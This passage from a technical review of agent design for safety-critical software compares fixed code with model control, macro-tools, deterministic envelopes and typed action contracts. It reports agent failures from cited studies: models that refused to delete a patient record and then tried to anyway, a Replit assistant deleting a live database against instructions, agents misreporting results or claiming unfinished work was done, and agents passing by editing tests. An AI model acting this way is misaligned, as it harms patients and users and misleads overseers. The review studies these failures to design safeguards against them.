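| Agent | Which of five tools to call, their arguments and order, when to stop, and the wording of the answer | 25.0% |

One of the agent's tools ran any query the model wrote, so the agent could do everything the direct design could and more. It took 4.8 steps on average and used about eight times as many tokens as the form. In eight of 60 runs, it reached the ten-step limit without answering. In others, it drew the wrong conclusion from a large set of partly relevant results, or found the right result and then misreported it. The misreporting could not happen with the form, because code returned the query's results directly.

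The agent solved six of the 20 tasks at least once. The form solved the same six and seven others, so in this experiment the agent's extra freedom did not help it solve any task that the form missed. However, the test contained no requests that fell outside the form's fields, which an agent might have handled better. The scoring was also stricter for the agent, because it compared the agent's written answer with the raw output of the correct query. A more lenient comparison raised the agent's score to 35.0%.

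The models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, date from 2024. With newer models, the COBOL comparison found a much smaller difference between control by code and control by a model. The ways the agent failed are still worth testing for.

### Sound plans and faulty code

Newer models make errors that are harder to see. Wu, Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, on data from 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision (*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, 2026). They used the results of a published analysis as the reference.

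The researchers used the model in three modes. In Chat, it could not run scripts on its own. In Code, it wrote and ran them on the user's computer, and in Cowork it had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The model did three tasks three times in each mode, for a total of 27 runs. The tasks were to propose research questions, to write and carry out an analysis plan, and to carry out a plan the researchers supplied.

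The model chose suitable statistical methods in all nine of its plans, but its code often departed from the plans. The most detailed Cowork plan left the number of injections out of a formula, but the code included it, which changed an estimate of how strongly initial eyesight predicted good vision from 1.434 to 1.329. All six Chat and Code runs that worked from their own plans analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because the code excluded eyes exactly on a boundary. Repeating the analysis or taking a majority vote among the runs would have given the same wrong number.

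When the researchers supplied the plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. The code still included the number of injections, although the plan excluded it and gave the reason. One Cowork run failed completely. Another ran without an error message but reported that patients with better initial eyesight kept good vision for a shorter time, the reverse of the reference result, and described this as a paradox.

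None of the original runs tested the assumptions behind the statistical model. After the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic checks, 17 of 18 runs did them. The language model could do these checks but usually skipped them unless asked, which is a good reason to make such a step compulsory. Three runs per combination are too few to rank the modes, and Cowork had both some of the best results and the worst failures. Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert compare the code with the plan, because neither a good plan nor a plausible result shows that the code is right.

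### Repeated actions and abandoned refusals

An agent can also act against its stated decision. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven models that could read and write files and run code for up to ten turns. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B, all first released in 2024 or earlier.

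One task asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but four of them then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times and then tried to run code that would delete the record. Yu and colleagues call this "safety drift". Their score counts any tool call in this task as a violation, so it does not distinguish reading the database from trying to delete the record.

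"Operational hallucination" is their term for repeating an action when nothing has changed. On a harmless task, Llama 3.1 calculated a company's average profit correctly and then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. The other six models finished that task without getting stuck. GPT-4o made at least three identical calls in a row on each of the other three tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did and kept refusing the deletion task.

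The study used only four tasks and did not measure how results vary over repeated runs, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Current models may behave differently. Both failures have simple fixes in code, such as ending the run after a refusal or after the third identical call. Yu and colleagues propose a supervising program that makes such checks. It flagged every recorded case of safety drift, but this was nearly guaranteed because it used the same rules that had scored the runs.

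### When restrictions become a cost

Developers often add structure to make up for a model's weaknesses, and models have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues for removing such structure. A harness is the software around a model, including its loop, tools and safeguards. In one of Anthropic's agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context window (the text it can process at once) was nearly full, so the developers added resets that cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so the resets were no longer needed.

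Structure can also hold a model back. A common design returns the full result of every tool call to the model. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, the model's accuracy on a test of web research rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers relying more on its models, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a broad move towards simpler agents as models get stronger, and warns that hand-designed workflows become rigid when their assumptions no longer hold.

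The best evidence comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which compares designs for agents that build machine-learning systems. Every design had the same model, hardware and time. Letting the model read files and run code itself produced by far the largest improvement. Neither coded search procedures nor teams of agents improved significantly on that. With GLM 5.2, a single agent working for 24 hours reached competition-medal standard in 55.7% of attempts. Three agents working in parallel did so in 52.4%, or 33.3% when they could also message each other.

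They then compared the single agent with four published systems that add much more structure. None did better than the single agent when it used a frontier model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the four had a higher average score than the single agent, although the difference was within the margin of error for medals. This fits the idea that structure helps weaker models more.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues apply a similar argument to engineering. They cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. They argue that certifiers should judge agents by their performance in tests and stop expecting automation to be deterministic.

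The machine-learning tasks suit agents particularly well because an agent can score each attempt on its own test data and submit the best one, and a failed attempt wastes only time. A hospital assistant can't give a patient several doses and keep the best result. Most of the structure that Brilliantov and colleagues tested also organised the search for a solution, so their results do not show that removing a limit check is safe.

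Developers can remove restrictions that compensate for a model's weakness once the model no longer has it. Confirmation before an irreversible action is different because it limits the harm from any mistakes the model still makes. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary, and suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse.

Structure can also save money even when it no longer improves the results. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes a company that used an agent loop to build software integrations, then replaced it with a more structured design. In November 2026, the new design cost 74.2% less on the development cases and took 61.9% less time, while both versions passed nearly all of their acceptance tests. The company made the structured design its standard product that month and kept the agent as a backup.

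Developers also cannot simply ask a strong model to decide which restrictions to keep. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to review earlier failures and improve an agent's harness. The model gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the harness without fixing the main problems.

### Rare failures and unpredictable paths

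An agent can perform better on average without becoming more dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They measured reliability by whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, copes with small changes, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does fail.

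Their measure of consistent outcomes can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the final score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, while another succeeds 90% of the time at each of the ten. Both have an average success rate of 90%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.64. A developer can find the task the first agent always fails and assign it to a person, but someone has to check all of the second agent's tasks because it might fail at any of them.

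Consistent results can still be wrong, as with the six analyses that left out the same 184 eyes. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. To show how severe a single failure can be, they cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Two runs that reach the same result by different routes can also fail in different ways, and they are harder to audit. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues reply that different routes can be equally valid, so tests should examine the results. This works well for load files, which an engineer can inspect before use, but less well for an agent that controls an infusion pump, where every step takes effect immediately and a correct final setting does not undo an earlier overdose.

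Rabanser and colleagues tested models that came out before GPT-6 Astra and other late-2026 systems, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed since. But even if a hospital's agent prepared 100,000 drug orders a year and got 99.9% of them right, 100 would be wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, pharmacists would have to review every order to be sure of finding them.

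## Macro-tools that hide fixed steps behind one call

Much of a typical agent run is routine, though the agent needs freedom for the unusual parts. A macro-tool puts a routine sequence of steps into code and leaves the model to decide when to run it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, recommends building tools around whole tasks for this reason, and cites failure rates above 50% when a task takes six or more calls in a row. If errors are independent, failing more than half the time over six calls means a model gets fewer than 89% of its calls right. Current models do much better in some of the tests below, so the case for macro-tools now depends more on the checks that code can make compulsory.

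### Choosing the sequence

A sequence suits a macro-tool if its steps rarely change and the model has nothing useful to decide along the way. Developers can look for such sequences in logs of past runs. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* represents the runs as paths through a graph and merges states that an expert considers equivalent, such as those reached by reading the same records in a different order. A program then finds the step that the most runs share. It adds the next step only if more than half of the runs that continued from that point took it, and stops when no step qualifies.

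*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the frequent tool sequences in its logs could not run as fixed code because they needed a decision along the way, such as which search result to open. *AgentSM* combines tools only if they belong to the same phase of the work, such as exploring data or validating a result. It also limits the size of each combination so that the tools do not all end up in one.

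A macro-tool built from logs of past runs can repeat the agents' mistakes. If most runs skipped the limit check, the tool would skip it too. The most frequent sequence may also have little to do with safety. On a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, the meta-tools method produced five tools, all of which log the agent in to an app. They saved 2.6 steps per task with GPT-5.1, but logging in is unlikely to be the step where a dosing assistant hurts someone. In safety-critical software, the hazard analysis is a better guide than the logs to which steps belong in the tool.

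### Building the tool

The table specifies "prepare dose" from the drug-order example. The 30-day limit is invented, like the other numbers in that example.

| Part of the tool | "Prepare dose" |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Patient number, and a drug from a fixed list |
| Checks before | The patient matches the open case, and the record has a kidney reading and a weight less than 30 days old, both with units |
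| Fixed steps | Choose the protocol, compute the dose, check the limits |
| Checks after | The dose is above zero, and a second routine gets the same number |
| Result | The dose, the protocol, and the values behind them |
| Errors | The failed check, and what the model may do next |

The arguments should include only what the code cannot obtain. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the model supplies whatever the first step needs. For later steps, code fills in any value that an earlier step returned, and the model supplies the rest. If a step returns several items and a later step needs one of them, the model also specifies how to choose. The model therefore never enters the weight or the dose. The fixed list of drugs prevents the model from inventing a drug, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

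The code also needs its own limits. In *DADL*, a macro-tool runs in a restricted environment, stops after 30 seconds unless the developer sets another limit, and can make only a set number of underlying calls. The system logs each of those calls under the macro-tool's name, so an auditor can still see each step. Some of these tools also remove fields the model doesn't need, and one cuts each search result from about 2 kilobytes to about 200 bytes. This saves money, but a dosing tool that trimmed the patient's record in the same way might remove the comment about recent weight loss.

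A useful error message includes what the model can do next. "Request failed" may lead the model to repeat the same call, while "kidney reading missing: ask the doctor or request a test" gives it two reasonable options. When a step fails inside one of the tools that Li and colleagues built, the tool returns a record of the finished steps and any intermediate result, and the model takes over from there.

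Failure halfway through is more serious if the tool has already changed something. "Write order" saves the order and then notifies the pharmacist. If the notification fails and the model calls the tool again, the patient could end up with two orders. A developer can prevent this by giving each order an identifier and making the tool reject any order it has already saved. The tool is then idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Nowaczyk lists idempotent tools, clear error codes and narrow authority for each tool among the measures for reliable agents, and notes that developers then have to manage the versions of all these tools.

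### What the model still decides

The model decides whether to call a macro-tool. In the meta-tools experiments, the agents kept their original tools and could ignore the new ones. They used the login tools in 98.2% of tasks on the simulated apps, where almost every task begins with a login. On a set of simulated websites, GPT-5.1 used the new tools in 30.6% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.3%. Model calls fell by 5.6% to 11.9%. Success rates generally rose, by up to 4.2 percentage points, but fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the apps, a drop the paper attributes to chance. The tools came from runs on the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on new kinds of task.

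A check inside a macro-tool therefore guarantees nothing if the agent can bypass it. If the drug-order agent also has a primitive tool that accepts any dose, the developer has to remove that tool or add the same check to it.

The model also chooses which tool to call and with what arguments. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) reviews a test of an agent for cancer treatment decisions on 20 fictional cases. The agent used tools correctly in 56 of the 64 instances where a case required one.

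Finally, the model reports the result to the user. It might receive a dose of 175 mg and report 157 mg to the doctor. The order would still be right, because "write order" takes the dose from the case record, but the doctor might act on the wrong number. The program can avoid this by displaying the stored dose directly.

### Four interfaces to the same functions

Paschalides and colleagues kept the underlying functions the same and changed only the tools a model used to call them. They wrote 81 scenarios in nine areas, including smart homes, warehouses, farms and healthcare. The easiest scenarios take one or two primitive calls and the hardest take nine or ten. Nine models attempted every scenario three times with each of four interfaces, making 8,748 runs.

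The first interface had eight to ten primitive tools. The second had four task-level tools, for checking status, carrying out actions, changing settings and analysing data. The third had two tools, one for reading and one for making changes, and the last had a single merged tool.

| Interface | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
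| 8–10 primitive tools | 0.42 | 0.20 | 10.2% | 12.9% |
| Four task-level tools | 0.49 | 0.40 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Two tools (read and change) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| One merged tool | 0.36 | 0.26 | 28.2% | 15.8% |

Eight of the nine models completed the most tasks with the four task-level tools. The advantage over primitive tools remained when the researchers adjusted for model size, subject area and difficulty. The choice of model mattered more than the interface. Averaged over the four interfaces, the best model completed 76% of its tasks and the worst 19%. Size did not reliably predict completion rates, since Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, completed 58% and GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion, completed 34%. More than half of the GPT-OSS runs ended in errors, mostly because the model wrote malformed calls.

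With a merged tool, the model cannot pick the wrong tool, but it has to specify the operation, the device and all the settings in the arguments. In 28.2% of these runs, it made no call, and in some of those it still reported that it had finished. In the house-security scenario, that would mean telling the owner that the doors are locked when nothing has locked them. Ordinary code can catch this by rejecting a final answer until the log contains the required calls. This check is useful with any interface, because even with task-level tools the model made no call in about one run in ten.

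The rise in correct arguments from 0.20 to 0.40 doesn't show that models fill in each field more accurately with macro-tools, because the score counts every argument of a missing call as wrong and solutions with primitive tools usually need more calls. In the house-security scenario, a model that stops after two calls misses six of the eight primitive calls but only one of the three task-level calls. Needing fewer calls is still a real benefit of macro-tools.

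The benchmark also can't separate the effect of fixed sequences from the effect of a shorter tool list, because some task-level tools run several operations while others have a mode argument. The two-tool interface shortens the list but mostly merges operations instead of sequencing them, and it completed no more tasks than the primitive tools did. This suggests that a shorter list is not enough to raise task completion.

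These results may not apply to stronger models. All nine models tested were small enough to run on one modest graphics card, most of them in heavily compressed form. Paschalides and colleagues accept that large cloud models can often use tools well without a carefully designed interface. The tests also used simulated devices. The best pairing, Qwen3 with the four task-level tools, completed only 79% of its tasks, which would be unacceptable in safety-critical software. Averaged over all models and interfaces, healthcare had the lowest completion rate of the nine areas, at 20%.

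### Calculators and solvers

A macro-tool can contain a calculation that experts have already validated. Ahn describes a study in which Goodell and colleagues gave agents a dedicated calculator for each clinical calculation task. Wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents. The calculators also worked better than letting the model search documents or run code it wrote itself. Ahn concludes that validated tools should do the computing, while the model selects the tool and explains the result.

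If the calculators were correct, the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong one, entering a wrong value or misreporting the answer. The LLaMA-based agents made these errors more than three times as often, so the choice of model still matters even with a good calculator. Even an error rate of 4.8% means that about one answer in 21 is wrong.

The calculators themselves can be wrong. *AgentMD* describes an agent that built 2,164 clinical calculators from the medical literature. They scored over 85% in quality checks and passed over 90% of their unit tests (short automatic tests of code). If 15% were faulty, about 325 calculators would repeat their errors even when an agent used them correctly. On a risk prediction test, the agent was right 87.7% of the time with these calculators, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. A library can therefore greatly improve average accuracy and still contain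 tools that are unsafe to use on patients.

Some tasks require a plan that satisfies several rules at once. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans training for runners. The model translates the runner's request into a few permitted calls, such as making Tuesday a rest day. A solver, a program that searches for a combination of values that meets every rule, then fills in the plan. The rules allow at most two intense sessions a week, never on consecutive days. They also cap the weekly distance, and limit any one day to half of the week's total and intense running to a tenth. A runner who covers 40 km a week can therefore do at most 4 km of intense running. If no plan satisfies both the rules and the request, the solver reports this to the model, which can revise its calls for up to five rounds.

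Chen and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on 400 combinations of runner and request, using five models.

| Method | Plans that met every safety rule | Score for following the request |
|---|---|---|
| Rules stated in the prompt | 79.1% | 69.2 |
| Model writes its own planning code | 97.6% | 80.3 |
| Model calls the fixed solver | 100% | 81.5 |

Across the five models, about 418 of 2,000 plans broke a rule when the rules were only in the prompt, and about 47 did when the model wrote the code. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model, which followed the rules in 99.8% of its plans with the prompt alone and in all of them when it wrote code. The solver's advantage is that a developer can know before the first run that every plan will meet the rules, whichever model makes the calls.

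The researchers scored the plans against the same rules the solver enforces, so a score of 100% doesn't establish that the plans are safe for a particular runner. The rules come from one coach's guidelines, which Chen and colleagues say may need adjusting, and if a runner's profile contained the wrong weekly limit, the solver would enforce it. The benchmark also left out requests that no safe plan could satisfy, so it did not test whether the model would explain the conflict to the runner or change the request without telling them.

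### Tools generated from alarm procedures

Amazon uses an agent to handle alarms at its warehouse loading docks. The written procedure has 44 questions, such as whether a robot's error rate is above its threshold, and 19 possible actions, ranging from redirecting packages to shutting down equipment. In the original system, a model wrote new code to answer each question every time an alarm went off. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, replaced that code with one saved tool per question. Each tool returns true, false or "no data", with the measured value, the threshold and an explanation. A model still works through the procedure and chooses the next question.

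Models write these tools before the system handles any alarms. An agent first answers the question on three sample cases, which produces a record of working code and real data formats. Another model writes the tool from this record and the written procedure. The tool then runs on a set of cases with known answers, and the model has up to three rounds to fix any mistakes. Of the tools written from the procedure alone, 75.7% were right on every case in a separate test set. Adding both the record and the repairs raised this to 94.5%.

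Most of the remaining failures involved four questions. Three had unusual values, such as missing readings, that neither the procedure nor the practice cases covered. The fourth had an ambiguous time window. After the researchers added cases and clarified the wording, the pass rate reached 99.9% in a trial with Claude Opus 4.6. By that point, improving the tools further depended mainly on people writing a clearer procedure.

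In a later test of the whole agent on 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. In the old system, the model sometimes used a similar but incorrect measurement, or reached the right answer and then misreported it to the coordinating model. The tools eliminated both kinds of mistake. In production, the median response time with Qwen3 32B fell by 42%.

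The improvement seems to come from the tools rather than from differences in the agents' training. When the researchers switched off the tools for the Qwen agent that had trained with them, its accuracy was 96.9%, about the same as the 97.2% of the agent that had never had them. Accuracy here means agreement with rules that experts specified, so it would not reveal mistakes in the rules themselves.

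Fixed code also made some data faults easier to find. One field had a different type in the live system than in the test system. Code that the model wrote afresh had adapted to the difference, which kept the system running but hid the fault. The saved tool raised the same error every time.

Another data source switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. This kind of change is more dangerous because it may not raise an error. For example, a tool with a threshold of 50 would return "false" every time. When a tool raises an error, the system falls back to having a model write code for that question, but a tool that runs normally on bad data doesn't trigger this. A separate monitoring agent detected the shift in values.

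### A radiotherapy assistant

Radiotherapy involves many specialised programs, and each depends on earlier results for the same patient. *RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) connected 26 functions at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to one assistant, which used GPT-5.2. Some functions do a lot of work in one call, such as outlining organs on a scan or predicting the radiation dose throughout the body, while others do simple tasks such as looking up a schedule. The model chooses the function and fills in its arguments, and the specialist program carries out the task. Before each call, code checks that the required inputs are present and that the patient, treatment course and plan match the open case.

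The model chose the right function in 98.8% of 7,800 single-request runs. More than half of its wrong choices came on requests deliberately written to resemble a neighbouring function.

The tests of the checks are more informative for safety. In 1,560 runs with a missing input, the model tried to proceed 44 times, and code blocked all 44 calls. In 360 further runs, an identifier did not match the open case. The mismatched call went through 343 times (95%) with the check switched off and never with it on. These runs used test services, so no real data was at risk.

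The model almost never detected a mismatch by itself, but a simple comparison in code stopped every one. This check is particularly important for macro-tools, which can make a wrong-patient error harder to notice. It can't catch the error if the doctor has opened the wrong patient's case.

Jiang and colleagues also tested tasks that needed several functions. The assistant made all the required calls in 96.5% of 600 runs of scripted scenarios, which averaged about five required calls each. It did so in 92.7% of runs of the scenarios that covered the whole course of treatment. When the researchers discarded the stored case information after every turn, the overall completion rate fell from 96.5% to 84.0%.

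Of the 21 incomplete runs, nine failed to pass a result on to a later function, and six ran a function out of order or before its prerequisites. These errors occurred between tool calls, where the model was still in control. Larger macro-tools could prevent some of them. For example, one task always requires aligning two scans and then assessing whether the patient needs a new plan. Code could run both steps in one call, but the clinician would lose a natural point to inspect the alignment.

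The assistant completed 96.7% of 360 runs on the past records of 60 real patients, though each run needed only two functions. A run counted as complete if the functions ran and returned readable results, whether or not those results were medically right. The function that assesses whether a patient needs a new plan matched what later happened for 55 of the 60 patients, and missed two of the 24 whose plans did change. Because the evaluation was offline, it could not test whether clinicians would have caught the errors or how much time the assistant would have saved them.

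### Keeping the primitive tools

Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, considered bundling operations into macro-tools but decided against it. Their agent analyses brain scans with 24 small tools, for example to remove the skull from an image, align two scans or outline a tumour. They accept that bundling would make the agent more reliable, but they wanted to avoid unnecessary steps, make new tools easy to add and test the agent's planning more rigorously. That last reason makes sense for a research project but would not justify the same choice in a hospital.

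Current models handled the small tools well. On tasks that compared scans over time, a single agent using GPT-5.4 took about 12 actions per case. It made 97.9% of the expected tool calls and almost no unnecessary ones. Its answers matched the reference 90.9% of the time. Some of the remaining errors came from the tools. With the work divided among several agents, GPT-5.4 made exactly the right calls in 64 cases, but 17 of those still had at least one wrong answer.

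Results were worse when one agent called others as if they were tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this arrangement made 55 preprocessing and segmentation errors in the 75 cases that compared scans over time, compared with two for a single agent. Agents repeated steps such as removing the skull from an image that no longer had one, which damaged the image and made the tumour outline less accurate. A developer could prevent this without bundling the tools by making the skull-removal tool check whether the skull is still there and stop if it isn't. Erdur and colleagues did not test a bundled version, so their results show that small tools can work but not whether they work better than bundled ones.

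Developers can also give the agent both macro-tools and primitive tools. Li and colleagues compared the two from the same point in a task. The macro-tool led to a better result in 37% of the situations they examined, the primitive tool did in 21%, and the choice made little difference in the rest. A macro-tool leaves the model fewer decisions to make when the tool's sequence fits the task, but it can also run unnecessary steps or hide an intermediate result that the model needs.

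Ordinary training did not teach models to tell these situations apart, so Li and colleagues propose CIPO, a method that trains them on direct comparisons. During training, the system returns to the first point in a run where the model could have used the other kind of tool, makes that choice instead and lets the model finish the task. The system then adjusts the reward for each run based on the difference between the two results, so the model gradually learns which kind of tool suits which situation.

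The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on three benchmarks. On average, models trained with primitive tools alone succeeded on 26.7% of tasks. Adding macro-tools raised this to 29.3%, and adding the comparisons raised it to 36.5%. A language model judged success and counted partly finished tasks, so the share of fully correct results was probably lower.

The same experiments tested the meta-tools method, which had mostly helped GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the two small models, it did worse than a plain agent on every benchmark. Adding macro-tools to an agent's existing tools gives the agent more to choose from, and a weak model may choose badly.

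Even a well-trained model will sometimes choose the wrong kind of tool, so training is not a substitute for removing a dangerous option. The drug-order assistant could keep its primitive tools for reading the note and the chart so that it can investigate a suspicious weight, but it would still have to use "prepare dose" to set the dose and "write order" to place the order.

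## Limited model decisions inside a fixed pipeline

When an agent has macro-tools, the model runs the job and calls fixed code for the routine parts. Developers can also reverse this so that code runs the job and calls the model for a decision at a few set points. At each point, code determines which answers are acceptable and what happens if the model doesn't give one. The model can then adapt the run to the case, but only in ways the developers have listed beforehand.

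### Forms of permitted choice

| Form | Example in the drug-order pipeline | What code settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a branch | Standard protocol, reduced protocol or referral to a pharmacist | The branches and the steps in each |
| Propose a value | The number of days until the next kidney test, from 1 to 14 | The limits, and what happens to a value outside them |
| Repeat a step | Read the weight again if the first reading has no unit | The maximum number of attempts, and what follows the last one |
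| Abstain | Answer "unclear" if the note and the chart disagree | Who receives the case |

A model that has to pick one of two protocols will pick one even if neither fits, so the list needs an option to decline. A program that limits attempts must also define what happens when the last one fails. If it accepts the last attempt anyway, the limit saves time but provides no protection.

Limited choices are also easy to test. If the model can pick any of the three branches and read the weight up to three times, there are ten possible sequences of steps, and a tester can try them all. Nine lead to a branch, and in the tenth all three readings fail.

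*Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these forms to focus an X-ray microscope at Argonne National Laboratory. The model, GPT-5, proposes a new lens position and scans a thin line on the sample to check its sharpness. Moving the lens also shifts the image, so after each new image, code prompts the model to check whether it overlaps with the previous one. Code calculates the shift if the model outputs yes, and a second agent searches for the lost feature if it outputs no. In one demonstration, the model settled on a focus after trying eight positions.

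The developers had good reason to do the calculation in code. They shifted 30 images by up to three pixels in each direction and asked GPT-5 for the offsets. Its answers were off by 3.0 pixels on average, while a standard algorithm got every offset right. Answering "no shift" every time would have given an average error of at most about 2.7 pixels.

The limits on the model vary in strictness. If it requests a motor position outside the permitted range, the tool rejects the request and returns an error. If it takes steps in an unexpected order, it gets a warning that it can ignore, and in the demonstration it ignored the warning to repeat a scan that had shown no clear peak. By default, a person must approve any script the model writes. The agent cannot control the facility's interlocks, such as the one that keeps the beam shutters closed while the door to the experiment is open. A warning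 is enough for the order of scans, where a mistake wastes some time, but not for the limit check on a dose.

### The Deterministic Envelope

Instead of limiting each choice, a developer can let the model work freely for a while and then check the result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call this design the Deterministic Envelope. It has four parts:

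1. The run starts from a fixed, accepted state. The system records it along with the prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. Inside the envelope, the model can call tools and revise drafts in any order. Nothing it produces is official yet.
3. A projection, written π, reduces each result to the properties that later steps use. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′), even if the model reached them by different routes.
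4. An exit check accepts a result only if π(y) meets conditions that people set before the run. The model cannot change these conditions.

An accepted result becomes the starting state for the next part of the process. After a rejection, the process stays at the last accepted state and can try again from there.

Mandl and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). Their exit check has seven conditions, including that the existing tests still pass, the agent adds no unapproved software library, and the acceptance tests are unchanged. Without that last condition, the agent could pass by editing the tests. They imagine three runs. The first meets all seven conditions. The second uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it. The third has differently structured code but the same relevant properties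 as the first, so the two are equivalent.

The requirement in this example doesn't specify whether the service should accept IBANs with lowercase letters. One version might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass.

The exit check comes too late if the model has already done something irreversible inside the envelope. Mandl and colleagues therefore base the model's freedom on whether people can undo the effects of its actions and how easily they can check its results.

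| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Wide freedom, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with spot checks or later review |
| Irreversible | Little freedom, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no model during the run |

Coding products set the boundary in different places. Claude Code can check individual actions before they run, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in an isolated branch of the code and cannot approve its own changes. Mandl and colleagues have not tested their design experimentally and offer no general method for choosing the projection.

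### What a drug-order projection can miss

An envelope could surround the step where the model drafts the drug order. The model would read the note and the chart in any sequence and propose an order, but it could not place one. Suppose the protocol also specifies one dose a day. The table shows how three exit checks would treat three drafts for the patient whose correct dose is 175 mg.

| What the check examines | 175 mg once a day | 350 mg once a day | 175 mg three times a day |
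|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, drug, and whether the dose exceeds 400 mg | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Patient, drug, and whether the dose matches a fresh calculation | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| The same, plus the number of doses a day | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The weakest check can't distinguish the three drafts because it tests only whether the dose exceeds 400 mg. Recalculating the dose catches the order for 350 mg, but not the order for 175 mg three times a day, which adds up to 525 mg, because the projection leaves out the frequency. Generating more drafts would not expose this gap if the program compared only their projections.

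A check can also look at the right properties but rely on bad data. Suppose the note mentions a recent weight loss of 12 kg, as in the earlier example, so that the right dose is 145 mg. A check that recalculates the dose from the weight on file would reject a correct draft for 145 mg and accept one for 175 mg. If the projection included the source and date of the weight, code could send the conflict to a pharmacist.

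A projection can also include too much. If it contained the exact wording of the comments on the order, harmless differences in wording would make equivalent drafts look different.

### Typed actions and the wrong client

In business software, a change can pass every check in the code and still affect the wrong record. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested "typed action contracts" in an application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. Each contract covers one action, such as creating a client, and specifies the action's inputs, who may use it, how to validate it and which existing function carries it out.

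The model sees only the actions the current user is allowed to perform. After the model picks one, code checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and validates the values. For sensitive or multi-step requests, the code also waits for the user to confirm.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, with six actions and 25 scenarios, many of them designed to provoke errors. Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once with the safeguards and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. The application's own server enforced permissions in both versions.

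| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed further human input | 8 | 0 |
| Time per routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Five of the six additional completions came from requests with ambiguous names or several steps. Better error messages also saved effort. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, validation named the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. Without validation, the model received a general failure message and guessed values until its third attempt succeeded.

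All three multi-step tasks failed without the safeguards. Sohail and Haider suggest that waiting for confirmation gave the model a more orderly pace. But the test version approved and sent all the actions within milliseconds, and the experiment cannot rule out that this caused the failures.

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. One was a note added to the wrong record. In the other, the user asked to update John's phone number, and the model picked one of three clients named John and reported success. The change passed the permission check and the schema check because the user had permission to edit all three clients and the new data had a valid format. Neither check had information about which John the user meant.

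With the safeguards on, code found three matches, listed them and changed nothing until the user chose one. This protection works only if the model searches by name. The contract also accepts a client's identifier, and a valid identifier for the wrong John matches exactly one record. The user knows which client the request was about and could still catch that mistake on a confirmation screen, but only if the screen shows the client's full name and the proposed change.

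Twenty-five trials are too few to show that unsafe changes are rare. Some of the protection can be established without trials, however, because the model cannot carry out an action that code has removed from its list.

The contracts can block valid work. One lacked default values for some fields, and five consecutive updates failed validation before the developers fixed the contract.

### Permitted plans in a 5G core

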